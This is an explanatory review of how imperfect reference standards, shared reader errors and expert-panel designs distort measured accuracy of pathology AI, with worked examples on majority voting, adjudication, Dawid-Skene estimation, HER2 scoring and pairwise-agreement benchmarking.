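If researchers know how often the reference is wrong, they can solve the two equations for Se and Sp to recover the true values. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives these corrections in full. In pathology, though, the reference's error rate is usually unknown because there is no better standard to check it against. *Evaluation of diagnostic tests without gold standards* (Hui and Zhou, 1998) reviews statistical methods for this situation, which estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests together.

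Such methods need an assumption in place of the missing truth, commonly that the tests err independently. If two readers are each right on a share *a* of yes-or-no cases and err independently, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of them. Under these assumptions, readers who agree on 82% of cases must each be right on 90%. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) starts from the same relationship between annotators' observable agreement and their unobservable accuracy. The inference fails if the readers share mistakes, because shared mistakes also count as agreement. Two readers who are each right on 90% of cases and make half of their mistakes together agree on 90%, and the formula would put their accuracy at almost 95%. In the simulations of *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, every correction method performed poorly when the errors of the test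 and the reference were linked.

### When readers share the reference's mistakes

A reader who shares mistakes with the reference can score higher than a more accurate reader. Suppose the reference is right on 90% of slides. An AI is right on 95%, and its errors are independent of the reference's. A pathologist is right on 90%, but the reference is also wrong on half of the slides the pathologist gets wrong. The counts below are for 1,000 slides with a yes-or-no answer.

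| | AI | Pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and reference both right | 855 | 850 |
| Reader and reference both wrong | 5 | 50 |
| Only the reference wrong | 95 | 50 |
| Only the reader wrong | 45 | 50 |
| **Agreement with the reference** | **86%** | **90%** |
| **True accuracy** | **95%** | **90%** |

The AI makes half as many errors as the pathologist but scores four points lower. The pathologist would still outscore the AI while sharing fewer than half of the reference's errors, as long as the share stayed above 30%. Chance alone would produce a share of 10%.

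*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that it is usually unsafe to assume the reference and the thing being tested are independent when both draw on the same phenomenon or process. This clearly applies to pathologists, who often share errors because they look at the same stained slice and, in many cases, had the same teachers.

AI systems can share errors with people too, because some images are hard. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, trained five designs of neural network on a public collection of magnified photographs of skin lesions. All the networks got the same images wrong far more often than chance would produce. The researchers then showed 190 of these images, and 80 that every network had got right, to six dermatologists with more than 20 years' experience. The dermatologists' majority diagnosis agreed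 with the collection's label at a kappa of 0.61 on the easy images, but only 0.08, barely above chance, on the difficult ones.

Some of the difficult images were blurred, and the researchers picked them because the networks disagreed with their labels, so some of the labels may be wrong. But if one of these dermatologists had supplied the reference, the networks would probably have received credit for many mistakes.

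Errors shared by the reader and the reference can raise or lower the reader's measured sensitivity or specificity, depending on how common the disease is, as Walter, Macaskill and colleagues (2012) showed in *Effect of dependent errors in the assessment of diagnostic or screening test*. The table works through a similar case, in which the reader and the reference both have a true sensitivity and specificity of 80%.

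| Slides with disease | Measured sensitivity, independent errors | Measured specificity, independent errors | Measured sensitivity, half of errors shared | Measured specificity, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38% | 78% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 68% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 78% | 38% | 86% | 62% |

Shared errors raise every figure compared with independent errors, but not always above the true 80%. When half of the errors are shared, the reader finds 87.5% of the diseased cases that the reference found and repeats 50% of the reference's false alarms. Measured sensitivity is a weighted average of these two percentages. When disease is rare, most of the reference's positives are false alarms, so the average falls towards 50%. When disease is common, it rises towards 87.5%. The middle row shows the true 80% only because the two distortions cancel out.

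### When the AI learned from the people who mark it

An AI can pick up a reference pathologist's mistakes much more thoroughly than a colleague would, because training adjusts the AI until its answers match the labels. Suppose the pathologist who wrote the reference in the earlier example also labelled the training slides, and the resulting AI is right on only 88% of test slides but repeats 70% of the pathologist's errors. It would agree with the reference on 92% of slides, scoring higher than both the pathologist who scored 90% and the far more accurate AI that scored 86%.

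Something similar seems to have happened with brain-wave recordings (EEGs). *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) tested models that sort recordings into normal and abnormal. On one public dataset, the models exceeded the usual level of agreement between human readers. The researchers attribute this to the dataset having been labelled by a single team, whose judgement the models learned to reproduce. On a related dataset, where the researchers expected more ordinary disagreement in the labels, the models only approached the top of the 82% to 88% range reported for human readers.

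Gitau, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stage Fine-Tuning of Pathology Foundation Models with Head-Diverse Ensembling*, trained a model to sort images of white blood cells into 13 types. Blood specialists then reviewed all 1,789 training and validation images on which the model and the label differed. They sided with the model on 975 (54.5%), so these apparent model errors were errors in the labels. They sided with the label on 624 and found both answers defensible on the other 190.

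The specialists also reviewed 1,954 training images on which the model and the label agreed, and judged that 156 (8.0%) had the wrong label. An ordinary accuracy score would count all 156 as successes. The model had seen these labels during training, so it was more likely to copy their errors than it would be on new images. The researchers also found that the labelling errors clustered among cell types that look alike and ran mostly in one direction, which makes them easy for a model to learn. For example, cells labelled as ordinary lymphocytes often turned out to be a variant type, but when a cell was labelled as the variant and the model called it ordinary, the model was usually wrong.

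Many developers respond to a doubtful reference by asking an expert to recheck the cases where the AI and the reference disagree. This misses the errors they share. In the example of 1,000 slides, suppose that a flawless expert reviews every disagreement and corrects the reference where it is wrong. The AI's score rises from 86% to 95.5%, close to its true 95%. The pathologist's rises from 90% to 95%, well above the true 90%, because the 50 slides that the pathologist and the reference both got wrong were never reviewed. The two now look almost equally good. To avoid this, the expert also needs to review a random sample of the agreements, as the blood specialists did.

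Using different people to label the training slides and the test slides also helps. *Development and retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* plans to have one lead pathologist regrade slides from several hospitals. This is only a partial safeguard, because any errors particular to that pathologist remain in the new reference.

### Does agreement between pathologists cap an AI's accuracy?

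AI systems can score higher than the rate at which human experts agree with one another, though many researchers believe they can't. On that view, if pathologists agree on 75% of cases, an AI can score at most 75%, and one that does has solved the task. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, found this claim in journal articles, university lectures and textbook authors' slides. They also cite an earlier count of 20 systems, across six papers, that had exceeded the supposed limit.

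The researchers' own test was a simulation in which two annotators gave yes-or-no labels to items that differed in a single measurement. The higher the measurement, the more likely an annotator was to say yes, but there was always some randomness. Each annotator labelled half of 1,000 training items, the researchers fitted a simple statistical model to those labels, and then the model and both annotators labelled 100 new items. Over 100 repetitions, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, while the model agreed with them at about 0.35.

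The model did better because it always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators sometimes gave the other one. If 70% of pathologists would call a slide cancer and the rest would not, two pathologists picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), but an AI that always answers "cancer" agrees with a random pathologist 70% of the time. The atypia slide from the American breast study split its 27 readers 9, 13 and 5. Two different readers picked at random would agree on it 35% of the time, and an AI that answered "atypia" would agree with a random reader 48% of the time.

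On average, no AI can agree with a randomly chosen pathologist more often than the most common answer does. This ceiling is higher than the agreement between pathologists, and it applies only to agreement. The AI's true accuracy can be higher than the ceiling, or much lower if the most common answer is wrong.

With a fixed reference, the equivalent limit is the reference's accuracy, as long as the AI errs independently. A perfect AI scores 90% against a reference that is right on 90% of slides. If an AI agrees with that reference on 94%, it must be repeating the reference's errors on at least 4% of all slides. A score above the reference's accuracy can therefore be evidence of copying, if the estimate of that accuracy is reliable.

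Richie and colleagues then varied the simulation by giving the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, making them more consistent, and hiding from the model some of the information that the annotators used. The model still scored above the annotators' agreement in a broad range of conditions, but it fell below when enough information was hidden. Missing information is common in pathology, where the AI usually lacks the patient's history. Agreement between annotators also correlated with agreement between the model and the annotators (0.48), which may be why the idea of a ceiling seems natural.

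None of this yet shows that an AI can be more accurate than the people who taught it. The classic demonstration is in *Who Said What* (2017), where Guan, Gulshan and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise handwritten digits from deliberately corrupted labels and tested it on correct ones. The network got 1.01% of the test digits wrong when all the training labels were correct, 2.29% when half had been replaced with a random wrong digit, and still only 8.23% when 80% were wrong.

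The network can learn from these labels because the errors are spread across the wrong digits. When 80% of the labels are wrong, a handwritten 7 is still labelled "7" 20% of the time, while each of the other nine digits appears about 9% of the time. Over thousands of 7s, the correct label is the most common, so the network learns it. If the labellers had all mistaken the same untidy 7s for 1s, the network would have learned to call them 1s, however many examples it saw.

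Pathologists make both kinds of error. If several pathologists draw the line between atypia and DCIS in different places, an AI trained on all of them will tend to draw it somewhere in the middle. Each pathologist's day-to-day inconsistency will also largely average out. The mole and melanoma study suggested that this inconsistency accounts for most of the disagreement between pathologists, so an AI trained on many readers has considerable room to improve on any one of them. But training can't remove a habit that nearly all of the readers share, such as overlooking invasion that the routine stain shows poorly.

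Proving that an AI has become more accurate than the doctors who labelled its training data also requires a better reference for testing than for training. Guan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs labelled by eye doctors, who agreed with one another 55.4% of the time and with their own earlier answers 70.7% of the time. The researchers tested the networks against the consensus of three retina specialists, who had discussed each disagreement until they resolved it. Even the basic network, trained on the doctors' average opinion, matched the consensus on 76% of images. These percentages aren't strictly comparable, because they come from different pairings of readers and possibly different mixes of cases, but they fit the idea that training averaged out some of the doctors' noise.

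### Experiments that change the labels

The calculations so far assume that the correct diagnosis is known. Researchers can also evaluate the same system against two sets of labels and measure how much its score changes.

Pathologists score how strongly breast cancer cells stain for HER2, a protein that several drugs target, on a scale from 0 to 3+. The low end of the scale has become more important because newer treatments work in tumours with little HER2 (*Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*). In the published version of that study, *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy* (Shamshoian et al., 2026), five experts scored 200 cases to provide a reference for a scoring AI. The AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on which experts were on the panel.

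Overall agreement can stay the same while many individual results change. In *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, Olayinka (2026) compared an AI's marks with those of five readers, who had marked cell nuclei in the same breast cancer images once unaided and once with a different algorithm's suggestions on the screen. In 19.6% of 5,188 pairs of readings, the reader agreed with the AI under one condition but not the other. These changes almost cancelled out, with 515 in one direction and 503 in the other, so overall agreement was 54.7% both times. The images came from only five slides and the unaided readings came first, so the study can't isolate the effect of the suggestions. Olayinka also estimated that the AI would agree with a new unaided reader between 42% and 63% of the time, depending on how strong a link was assumed between the AI's answers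 and the readers'.

*A Data-Centric Framework for Intraoperative Fluorescence Lifetime Imaging for Glioma Surgical Guidance* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the way brain tissue glows under light to estimate how densely tumour cells fill the tissue at the edge of an operation. A neuropathologist labelled the samples. To improve the labels, the researchers picked 12 samples whose labels looked suspect, because most of their data points had low confidence scores, and 11 control samples with mostly high scores. The same neuropathologist regraded all 23 without seeing the earlier answers, and changed 6 of the suspect labels and 4 of the control labels. Accuracy rose from 60.4% to 70.0% on the suspect samples but fell from 92.0% to 86.5% on the controls.

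The researchers conclude that relabelling helps where the first label was wrong and does harm where it was right. A less comfortable explanation is that the control samples were the ones on which the classifier and the first labels agreed most closely, so almost any change would lower the score, just as almost any change to the suspect samples would raise it. One expert's second opinion can't show which reading was right. The more striking result may be that the expert changed 10 of 23 labels.

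Changing the reference can also change which AI appears best. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026) collected two sets of labels for 650 chest X-rays, both from qualified experts. For one set, radiologists looked only at the image. For the other, they read only the original report, written by a radiologist with whatever was known about the patient at the time. The paper scored models by AUC, which does not change merely because one set labels more cases positive. The models' scores still differed substantially between the two sets, and for some diseases the model that came first under one set did badly under the other. Pathology studies face a very similar choice of reference between a hospital's original diagnosis and a fresh reading of one scanned slide.

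Whether an AI appears to help people can depend on the reference. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI assistant designed to be wrong on 30% of them. Scored against the public dataset's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with the assistant, a statistically significant gain. The researchers then had one radiologist and two trainees grade the same X-rays, and these readers judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the assistant, which was not significant in the main analysis.

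Most of that shrinkage came from dropping the uncertain images, since the original labels gave a similarly small gain on the remaining 27. But when the researchers restored the uncertain images and counted them all as healthy, or all as arthritic, the gain was still not significant. The assistant had mostly moved students towards the dataset's labels on images that the new readers could not classify. The new reference was not clearly better than the old one. Its three readers agreed poorly on the exact grade before they discussed the cases (kappa 0.18), and they tended to give higher grades than the original labellers.

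## How are several experts' opinions combined into one reference?

Any single pathologist makes mistakes, so researchers often ask several experts to diagnose each case and combine their answers into one reference. In *Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025), Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues reviewed 318 studies that tested a diagnostic method against the opinion of an expert panel. The studies were published between 2012 and 2022 and came from many branches of medicine. Almost a third of the methods were software, including AI. The median panel had three members, and the panels reached their decisions in different ways.

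| How the panel decided | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts answered alone, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combined the answers | 33% |
| Experts discussed every case | 27% |
| Experts answered alone, then discussed the cases on which they disagreed | 11% |
| Experts answered alone, and a further expert settled disagreements | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

### A single expert

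Some studies rely on one expert. This is cheap and applies the same criteria to every slide, which helps when the slides come from hospitals that grade differently. But that person's errors and habits go into the reference, and without a second opinion, nobody can tell which cases were doubtful.

### Majority vote

Suppose three pathologists answer a yes-or-no question, each is right on 80% of cases, and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 38.4%, so the majority is right on 89.6%. With five such pathologists, the majority would be right on 94.2%.

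This calculation assumes that every slide is equally hard. Suppose instead that each pathologist is right on 95% of the plain slides and 40% of the subtle ones, and still averages 80% overall. The majority of three is then right on only 82% of all slides. Voting corrects mistakes that only a minority of the pathologists make, so it beats a single reader on the plain slides (99%). It does worse than a single reader on the subtle ones (35%), because each pathologist is usually wrong on those. With five voters, the majority would be right on only 32% of the subtle slides.

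A vote can also end in a tie. Petzold, Wessely and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, trained an AI to distinguish squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, from ordinary warts, which can look similar in small or shallow samples. Six specialists in skin pathology independently diagnosed the 73 test slides. They all agreed on 43 (59%) and split three to three on five.

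The researchers' main reference was the original diagnosis from routine practice. On four slides that diagnosis was cancer, but most of the six specialists chose wart. It isn't clear which diagnosis was right. The original pathologists knew the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location, while the specialists saw only the image. But the researchers suggest that pathologists in routine practice may prefer to call a doubtful lesion cancer to avoid missing one.

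| Reference | AI's accuracy on cancers | AI's accuracy on warts |
|---|---|---|
| Original diagnosis (73 slides) | 82.4% | 97.4% |
| Majority of the six specialists (68 slides, without the ties) | 85.2% | 95.1% |

The AI's scores barely changed, but some of the slides counted as its errors did. It had called one slide originally diagnosed as cancer a wart with 99.7% confidence, and all six specialists agreed with it. It also matched the specialists on every slide where they were unanimous. Measured against the original diagnoses, the average specialist was right on 78.9% of cancers and 91.5% of warts, slightly worse than the AI. The six specialists did better when the researchers combined their votes. Using the share of votes for cancer as a score gave an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.96 for the AI.

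### Calling in another expert

In one form of adjudication, two pathologists read every slide and a third settles their disagreements. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a vote among all three, because the third reader can't outvote two who agree. If each is independently right on 80% of cases, the first two are both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on 32%. The third settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, which adds 25.6 points for a total accuracy of 89.6%. This method takes an average of 2.32 readings per case instead of 3.

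Researchers can use the saving to recruit a more accurate third reader. One who is right on 95% of the disputed cases would raise the reference's accuracy to 94.4%. No third reader could raise it above 96%, because nobody re-examines the 4% of cases that both first readers got wrong. That percentage is higher when readers tend to make the same errors.

But one adjudicator decides all the borderline cases, so for the slides where pathologists differ most, the reference is again a single expert's opinion. On a graded scale, the adjudicator may even choose a grade that neither of the first two readers gave.

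### Discussion

Discussion has an advantage over voting because one member can point out something the others overlooked. In the American breast biopsy study, a majority vote would have recorded DCIS on the slide where two of the three specialists had at first missed the invasive cancer.

Meetings are slow, however, and a senior or confident member may sway the others. Like colleagues in one hospital, the members may also come to share a dividing line between diagnoses that another panel would not use. If the experts discuss every case from the start, the researchers have no record of how much they disagreed. Independent readings before the meeting, like the breast panel's, provide one.

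There is little direct evidence on whether discussion gives better labels than adjudication. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared the two methods on mitotic figures, the dividing cells that pathologists count to judge how fast a tumour is growing. In one version of the dataset, a third pathologist settled the disagreements between two others, while in the other version the original two settled them together. The jointly settled version contained 30 more mitotic figures, a difference of 0.22%.

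AI systems trained and tested on each version scored almost the same, with an F1 of 0.791 for the third pathologist's version and 0.790 for the joint one. (F1 combines the share of real mitotic figures a system finds with the share of its detections that are real.) But similar scores can hide differences on individual cells, and each system was tested on the same kind of labels it was trained on, so the result can't show which version was closer to the truth.

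### Weighting readers by their reliability

A majority vote counts every expert equally, which wastes information if some are much more accurate than others. Suppose pathologist A is right on 95% of slides, B and C are each right on 70%, and their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right on 88.9% of slides, so it is less accurate than A alone.

If researchers knew how reliable the readers were, they could weight the answers. For a yes-or-no question:

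odds of cancer = p / (1 − p) × one factor for each reader

Here p is the share of slides that show cancer. Each reader who says "cancer" multiplies the odds of cancer by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), and each reader who says "healthy" multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. Suppose that p is 0.5, so the odds start at 1, and that sensitivity and specificity are both 0.95 for A and both 0.7 for B and C. If A says "cancer" and B and C say "healthy", the odds are 1 × (0.95 / 0.05) × (0.3 / 0.7)² = 3.5, so the probability of cancer is 78% and the weighted answer agrees with A.

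Usually nobody knows these figures, because measuring them would require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the readers' error rates and the correct answers together. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a first guess at the correct answer for each slide, typically the majority vote.
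2. Treat the guesses as correct and work out each reader's error rates, meaning how often the reader gives each possible answer when the correct answer is benign, when it is atypia, and so on. Work out how common each diagnosis is as well.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each diagnosis for every slide.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, using the new probabilities as the guesses, until the figures stop changing.

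In the example, A agrees with the majority vote on 89% of slides, and B and C on 79% each. When B and C both disagree with A, these first estimates give A only a 36% chance of being right. The next round raises the chance to 46%, and the round after that to just over 50%. With enough slides, further rounds bring it to the correct 78%. Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure". The method can identify A as the best reader because A agrees with B and with C on 68% of slides, while B and C agree with each other on only 58%.

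*The Dawid-Skene model with priors*, a tutorial for the PyMC3 software, applies a version of this model to 500 items that five people had sorted into four categories. The model estimated that one person was right on 89% to 97% of items, depending on the category, and the other four on 50% to 74%. The majority vote was right on 464 items and the model on 479.

The method assumes that readers make errors independently, but pathologists often don't. If B and C had trained together and always gave the same answer, the method could rate them as perfect and A as wrong on 32% of slides. *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation* (2013) also warns against judging people by how well they agree with others, since a lone accurate annotator would look like the outlier.

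In the original model, each reader's error rates for a given diagnosis are also the same on easy and hard slides. The model needs a lot of data, because three experts who read 200 slides may see only a handful of cases of a rare diagnosis.

Researchers can test a combining method when a better reference exists for some of the cases. Fytas and colleagues did this with chest X-rays, comparing the results of majority voting, the Dawid–Skene method and others with labels from a dataset in which experts had resolved their disagreements. They then applied the methods to a collection that had no such labels.

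### When readers help to write their own reference

A panel's members have an advantage when researchers score them against the panel's own answers. Take the three pathologists who are each right on 80% of cases, and whose majority is right on 89.6%. An outside pathologist of the same skill agrees with the majority when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104 = 74%

A panel member disagrees with the majority only when both colleagues give the opposite answer. That happens when the member is right and both colleagues are wrong, or the reverse:

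1 − (0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8²) = 84%

The ten-point difference arises entirely because the member's own vote counts toward the majority. An AI that is right on 90% of cases agrees with the majority on 0.9 × 0.896 + 0.1 × 0.104 = 82% of cases. It scores two points lower than the panel members, although it makes half as many mistakes, and eight points higher than the outside pathologist.

The size of the advantage depends on the size of the panel.

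| Experts on the panel | Reference is right | Outside reader (80% accurate) agrees | Panel member (80% accurate) agrees | AI (90% accurate) agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% | 100% | 74% |
| 3 | 90% | 74% | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 94% | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| 11 | 99% | 79% | 80% | 89% |

Researchers can remove the advantage by scoring each panel member against only the other members. With a panel of three, this leaves two people, who often disagree. If a coin toss settles their ties, the reference is right on only 80% of cases, no better than a single reader. Adding a fourth expert solves this, because each expert can then be scored against the majority of the other three. Each expert scores 74%, while the AI averages 82% against the same four trios, which restores its eight-point lead. Scoring the AI against a larger, more accurate panel instead would favour it.

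*Gamified Crowdsourcing as a Novel Approach to Lung Ultrasound Dataset Labeling* (2023) used this approach with six experts. The researchers scored each expert against the majority vote of the other five, which gave them six extra references.

*How Many Annotators Do We Need?* (2020) had a milder version of the problem. It counted a cell as a mitotic figure if at least seven of twelve pathologists had marked it, then scored each of the twelve against that list. For each of the five pathologists who matched the list least, AI systems trained on that pathologist's labels performed about as well as the pathologist did. A pathologist's own vote decided a label only when exactly six of the other eleven had marked the cell, so the advantage from including that vote was probably small, though it affected the most disputed cells.

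In the skin tumour study's main comparison, the six specialists had no part in the original diagnoses, so they did not have the advantage of being compared with a reference they had helped set. The breast panel's 90.3% agreement with its own reference includes this advantage.

### When the choice of experts changes the result

A panel can favour some readers over others even when none of its own members are being scored, because experts use different cutoffs between diagnostic categories. This can matter a lot for the HER2 score in breast cancer, which depends on how strongly and completely the stain outlines the tumour cells.

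| Score | Staining of the cell membrane | Usual category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, or faint and incomplete in at most 10% of tumour cells | HER2-negative |
| 1+ | Faint and incomplete in more than 10% | HER2-low |
| 2+ | Complete but weak to moderate in more than 10% | A gene test decides between HER2-positive and HER2-low |
| 3+ | Complete and intense in more than 10% | HER2-positive |

*Independent Validation of a HER2-Low Focused Immunohistochemistry Scoring System* (2024) points out that the difference between HER2 scores of 0 and 1+ had no practical consequence for two decades. Both scores counted as negative, and drugs that target HER2 were only for HER2-positive tumours.

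That changed with trastuzumab deruxtecan, an antibody that carries a chemotherapy drug to cells with HER2 on their surface. *Accuracy of human epidermal growth factor receptor 2 (HER2) immunohistochemistry scoring* (Wróbel, Vandenberghe and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence. In a trial of patients with HER2-low cancer that had spread, the new drug kept the disease from progressing for a median of 10.1 months, compared with 5.4 months for standard chemotherapy. A score of 1+ instead of 0 could now make a patient eligible for it. A later trial found a similar benefit in "HER2-ultralow" tumours, which score 0 but have some faint staining, so pathologists now also have to distinguish these from other tumours that score 0.

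*Systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence in classifying HER2 status* cites studies in which pathologists' agreement on the four HER2 scores ranged from 29%, for 170 biopsies at 15 institutions, to 94%. Some of this variation comes from differences in the number of readers, the staining methods and the reference. ASCO AI in Oncology's *HER2 scoring interpretation concordance across computational pathology models* quotes researchers who say that no universally accepted reference standard exists for the lowest levels of HER2.

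On this task, Shamshoian and colleagues found that an AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on which experts wrote the reference. The Boston company PathAI was testing its own AI, and *Accurate quantification of slide level HER2 scores in breast cancer*, by Shanis, Cabeen and colleagues, lists Shamshoian among PathAI's staff. Besides testing the AI alone, the researchers had 20 pathologists trained in HER2 scoring read the 200 breast cancers with and without its help. The pathologists worked in two groups, with three weeks between the two rounds. None of them sat on the five-member reference panel, which scored the cancers without the AI.

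According to the 2025 preprint *Impact of a machine learning-powered algorithm on pathologist HER2 IHC scoring*, agreement between the pathologists was below 70% in a significant fraction of cases. With the AI's help, they agreed with one another more often and more often recognised tumours that the panel had placed above the cutoff between 0 and 1+ or between 1+ and 2+. Some pathologists overrode the AI much more than others, and those who were more accurate without it made better overrides.

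That finding is more credible because a developer has little reason to exaggerate how much its product's score depends on the panel. It also makes the reported benefit of AI assistance harder to interpret, because the researchers measured the pathologists' accuracy against a panel too. Both versions conclude that the tool may improve accuracy and consistency, but the 2026 journal version adds that pathologists may need to interpret the tool's advice more consistently.

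The choice of panel members can change an AI's measured accuracy. For example, two of five experts might score a tumour with faint staining in roughly 10% of its cells as 1+, while the other three score it 0. Of the ten possible panels of three, three would have a majority for 1+ and seven a majority for 0. An AI that answers 1+ would be marked right or wrong depending on which three experts were chosen. If its training had led it to use a low threshold for 1+, the same thing would happen on many similar tumours.

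Training the experts together can reduce this variation. Wróbel and colleagues, who work for AstraZeneca, one of the companies that sell trastuzumab deruxtecan, had three pathologists rescore 500 breast cancers. Each pathologist first attended an hour's lecture and scored 30 practice cases. Anyone who matched the existing consensus on fewer than 85% of the practice cases had to review the discrepancies with a trainer. The three then agreed well on the line between 0 and 1+, with a kappa of 0.79. This shows that pathologists can learn to apply a common line, but the existing consensus on the practice cases had already determined where that line was.

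All three pathologists gave the same score for only 274 of the 484 tumours that received a consensus score. The other 210 references (43%) came from a two-to-one vote. The hospitals' earlier scores matched the consensus on whether a tumour was 0 or at least 1+ for 90% of tumours, or 86% after the researchers adjusted for how common each score is in practice. Wróbel and colleagues note that a hospital's score could count as wrong even if it matched one of the three pathologists' scores.

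### Recommendations for expert panels

Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend that researchers report the panel's size and expertise, what information the experts saw and how they settled disagreements. They also advise against dropping the cases on which the panel disagreed, because this makes the test look more accurate than it is.

Another recommendation is to ask the experts how certain they are, which only 5% of the studies did. Forcing every case into "disease" or "no disease" discards that information. The five tied skin tumours, for example, could stay in the test as cases with a 50% probability of cancer, and either answer from the AI would earn half a point.

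In 18% of the studies, the panel saw the result of the test it was helping to evaluate. The extra information may help experts reach better diagnoses, but seeing an AI's answer may also sway them towards it, which would inflate the AI's measured accuracy. Kellerhuis and colleagues recommend withholding the result.

They offer no ideal panel size, because researchers still know little about how the number of experts affects a panel's accuracy. In the arithmetic above, a panel of five readers who are each right on 80% of cases is almost five percentage points more accurate than a panel of three. Real panels probably gain less, because their members make some of the same errors.

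## Can an AI be judged as one more reader, without a reference?

Some researchers avoid the problems of expert panels by using no reference. They treat the AI as one more reader, measure how often each pair of readers agrees, and check whether the AI agrees with the pathologists as often as the pathologists agree with one another.

In *Improved Statistical Benchmarking of Digital Pathology Models Using Pairwise Frames Evaluation*, Gerardin, Shamshoian and colleagues (2023) object to expert panels because members have an advantage when scored against their own panel, and because the rule for settling split votes may change the AI's result.

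### Comparing every pair of readers

Take again three pathologists who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and an AI that is right on 90%, all with independent errors. The pathologists agree with one another on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

and the AI agrees with each of them on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

The AI is six points ahead, but it was two points behind when the pathologists formed a panel and their votes counted towards the reference.

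The size of the lead is hard to interpret, though. If the pathologists were right on only 60% of slides, they would agree with one another on 52% and with the AI on 58%. The AI would still be six points ahead in agreement, but its lead in accuracy would be 30 points instead of 10.

The result also depends on which pairs go into the average. Suppose a study tests three such AIs, and they agree with one another on 95% of slides because they learned from similar data. Including those pairs raises each AI's average from 74% to 82% with no gain in accuracy. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025), which compared three AI systems with three pathologists, left out the pairs of AIs for this reason.

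Other studies add the AI to the group and compute one agreement figure for everyone. *Automated Assessment of Ki-67 Labeling Index Using Cell-Level Detection and Classification* did this for an AI that estimates the share of tumour cells carrying Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. With the AI added to three pathologists, the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement for numerical scores, was 0.95, comparable to the figure for the pathologists alone. This is a lenient test because only three of the six pairs in a group of four include the AI. If pathologists agreed with one another on 90% of cases and with the AI on 80%, the average over all six pairs would be 85%, only 5 points below the pathologists' own figure.

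### The advantage of being in the middle

The arithmetic above assumes that the pathologists' errors are independent. If they share some, pairwise agreement rewards an AI for making the same ones.

Suppose 100 slides in a set of 1,000 mislead every pathologist, perhaps because the routine stain hides the invasion. Each pathologist reads 800 of the other 900 correctly, and pathologists make their errors on those 900 independently. The table compares a pathologist with three hypothetical AIs.

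| Reader | Right on the 100 misleading slides | Right on the other 900 | Accuracy | Agreement with each pathologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another pathologist | 0 | 800 | 80% | 82% |
| AI that is misled by the same slides | 0 | 900 | 90% | 90% |
| AI that is never misled by them | 100 | 800 | 90% | 72% |
| Perfect AI | 100 | 900 | 100% | 80% |

Two of the AIs are equally accurate, but one seems far better than the pathologists and the other far worse. The perfect AI seems slightly worse than the pathologists because it disagrees with all of them on the 100 slides where they are all wrong.

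On a graded scale, the AI closest to the middle of the group agrees best with the other readers. If five pathologists give a tumour grades of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the average squared difference between two of them is 2.0. An AI that answers 3 has an average squared difference from them of 0.8. Its score would be the same if the correct grade were 2 or 4.

The middle of a group of readers depends on who is in the group. *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* compared how local pathologists in Japan, a central committee of pathologists and an AI estimated the share of tumour cells in 204 lung cancer samples. The local pathologists tended to give higher estimates than the committee, and the AI and the committee agreed more closely than any other pair. This AI would therefore look like an outlier if judged among the local pathologists, but more like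 an expert if judged among the committee's members.

Being in the middle of the group is still often a good sign, because scattered mistakes largely average out. How well pairwise agreement indicates accuracy therefore depends on how many mistakes the pathologists share, which can't be determined from the agreement figures.

### Replacing a pathologist with the AI

Interchangeability is a more practical form of the same idea. Researchers ask whether replacing one reader with the AI would increase disagreement. For a yes-or-no question:

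increase in disagreement = share of cases on which the AI and a pathologist disagree − share on which two pathologists disagree

If the increase in disagreement is smaller than a margin the researchers fixed in advance, they call the AI interchangeable with the pathologists. In the example with independent errors, disagreement falls from 32% to 26%, so the AI passes. In the table above, replacing a pathologist with the perfect AI raises disagreement from 18% to 20%.

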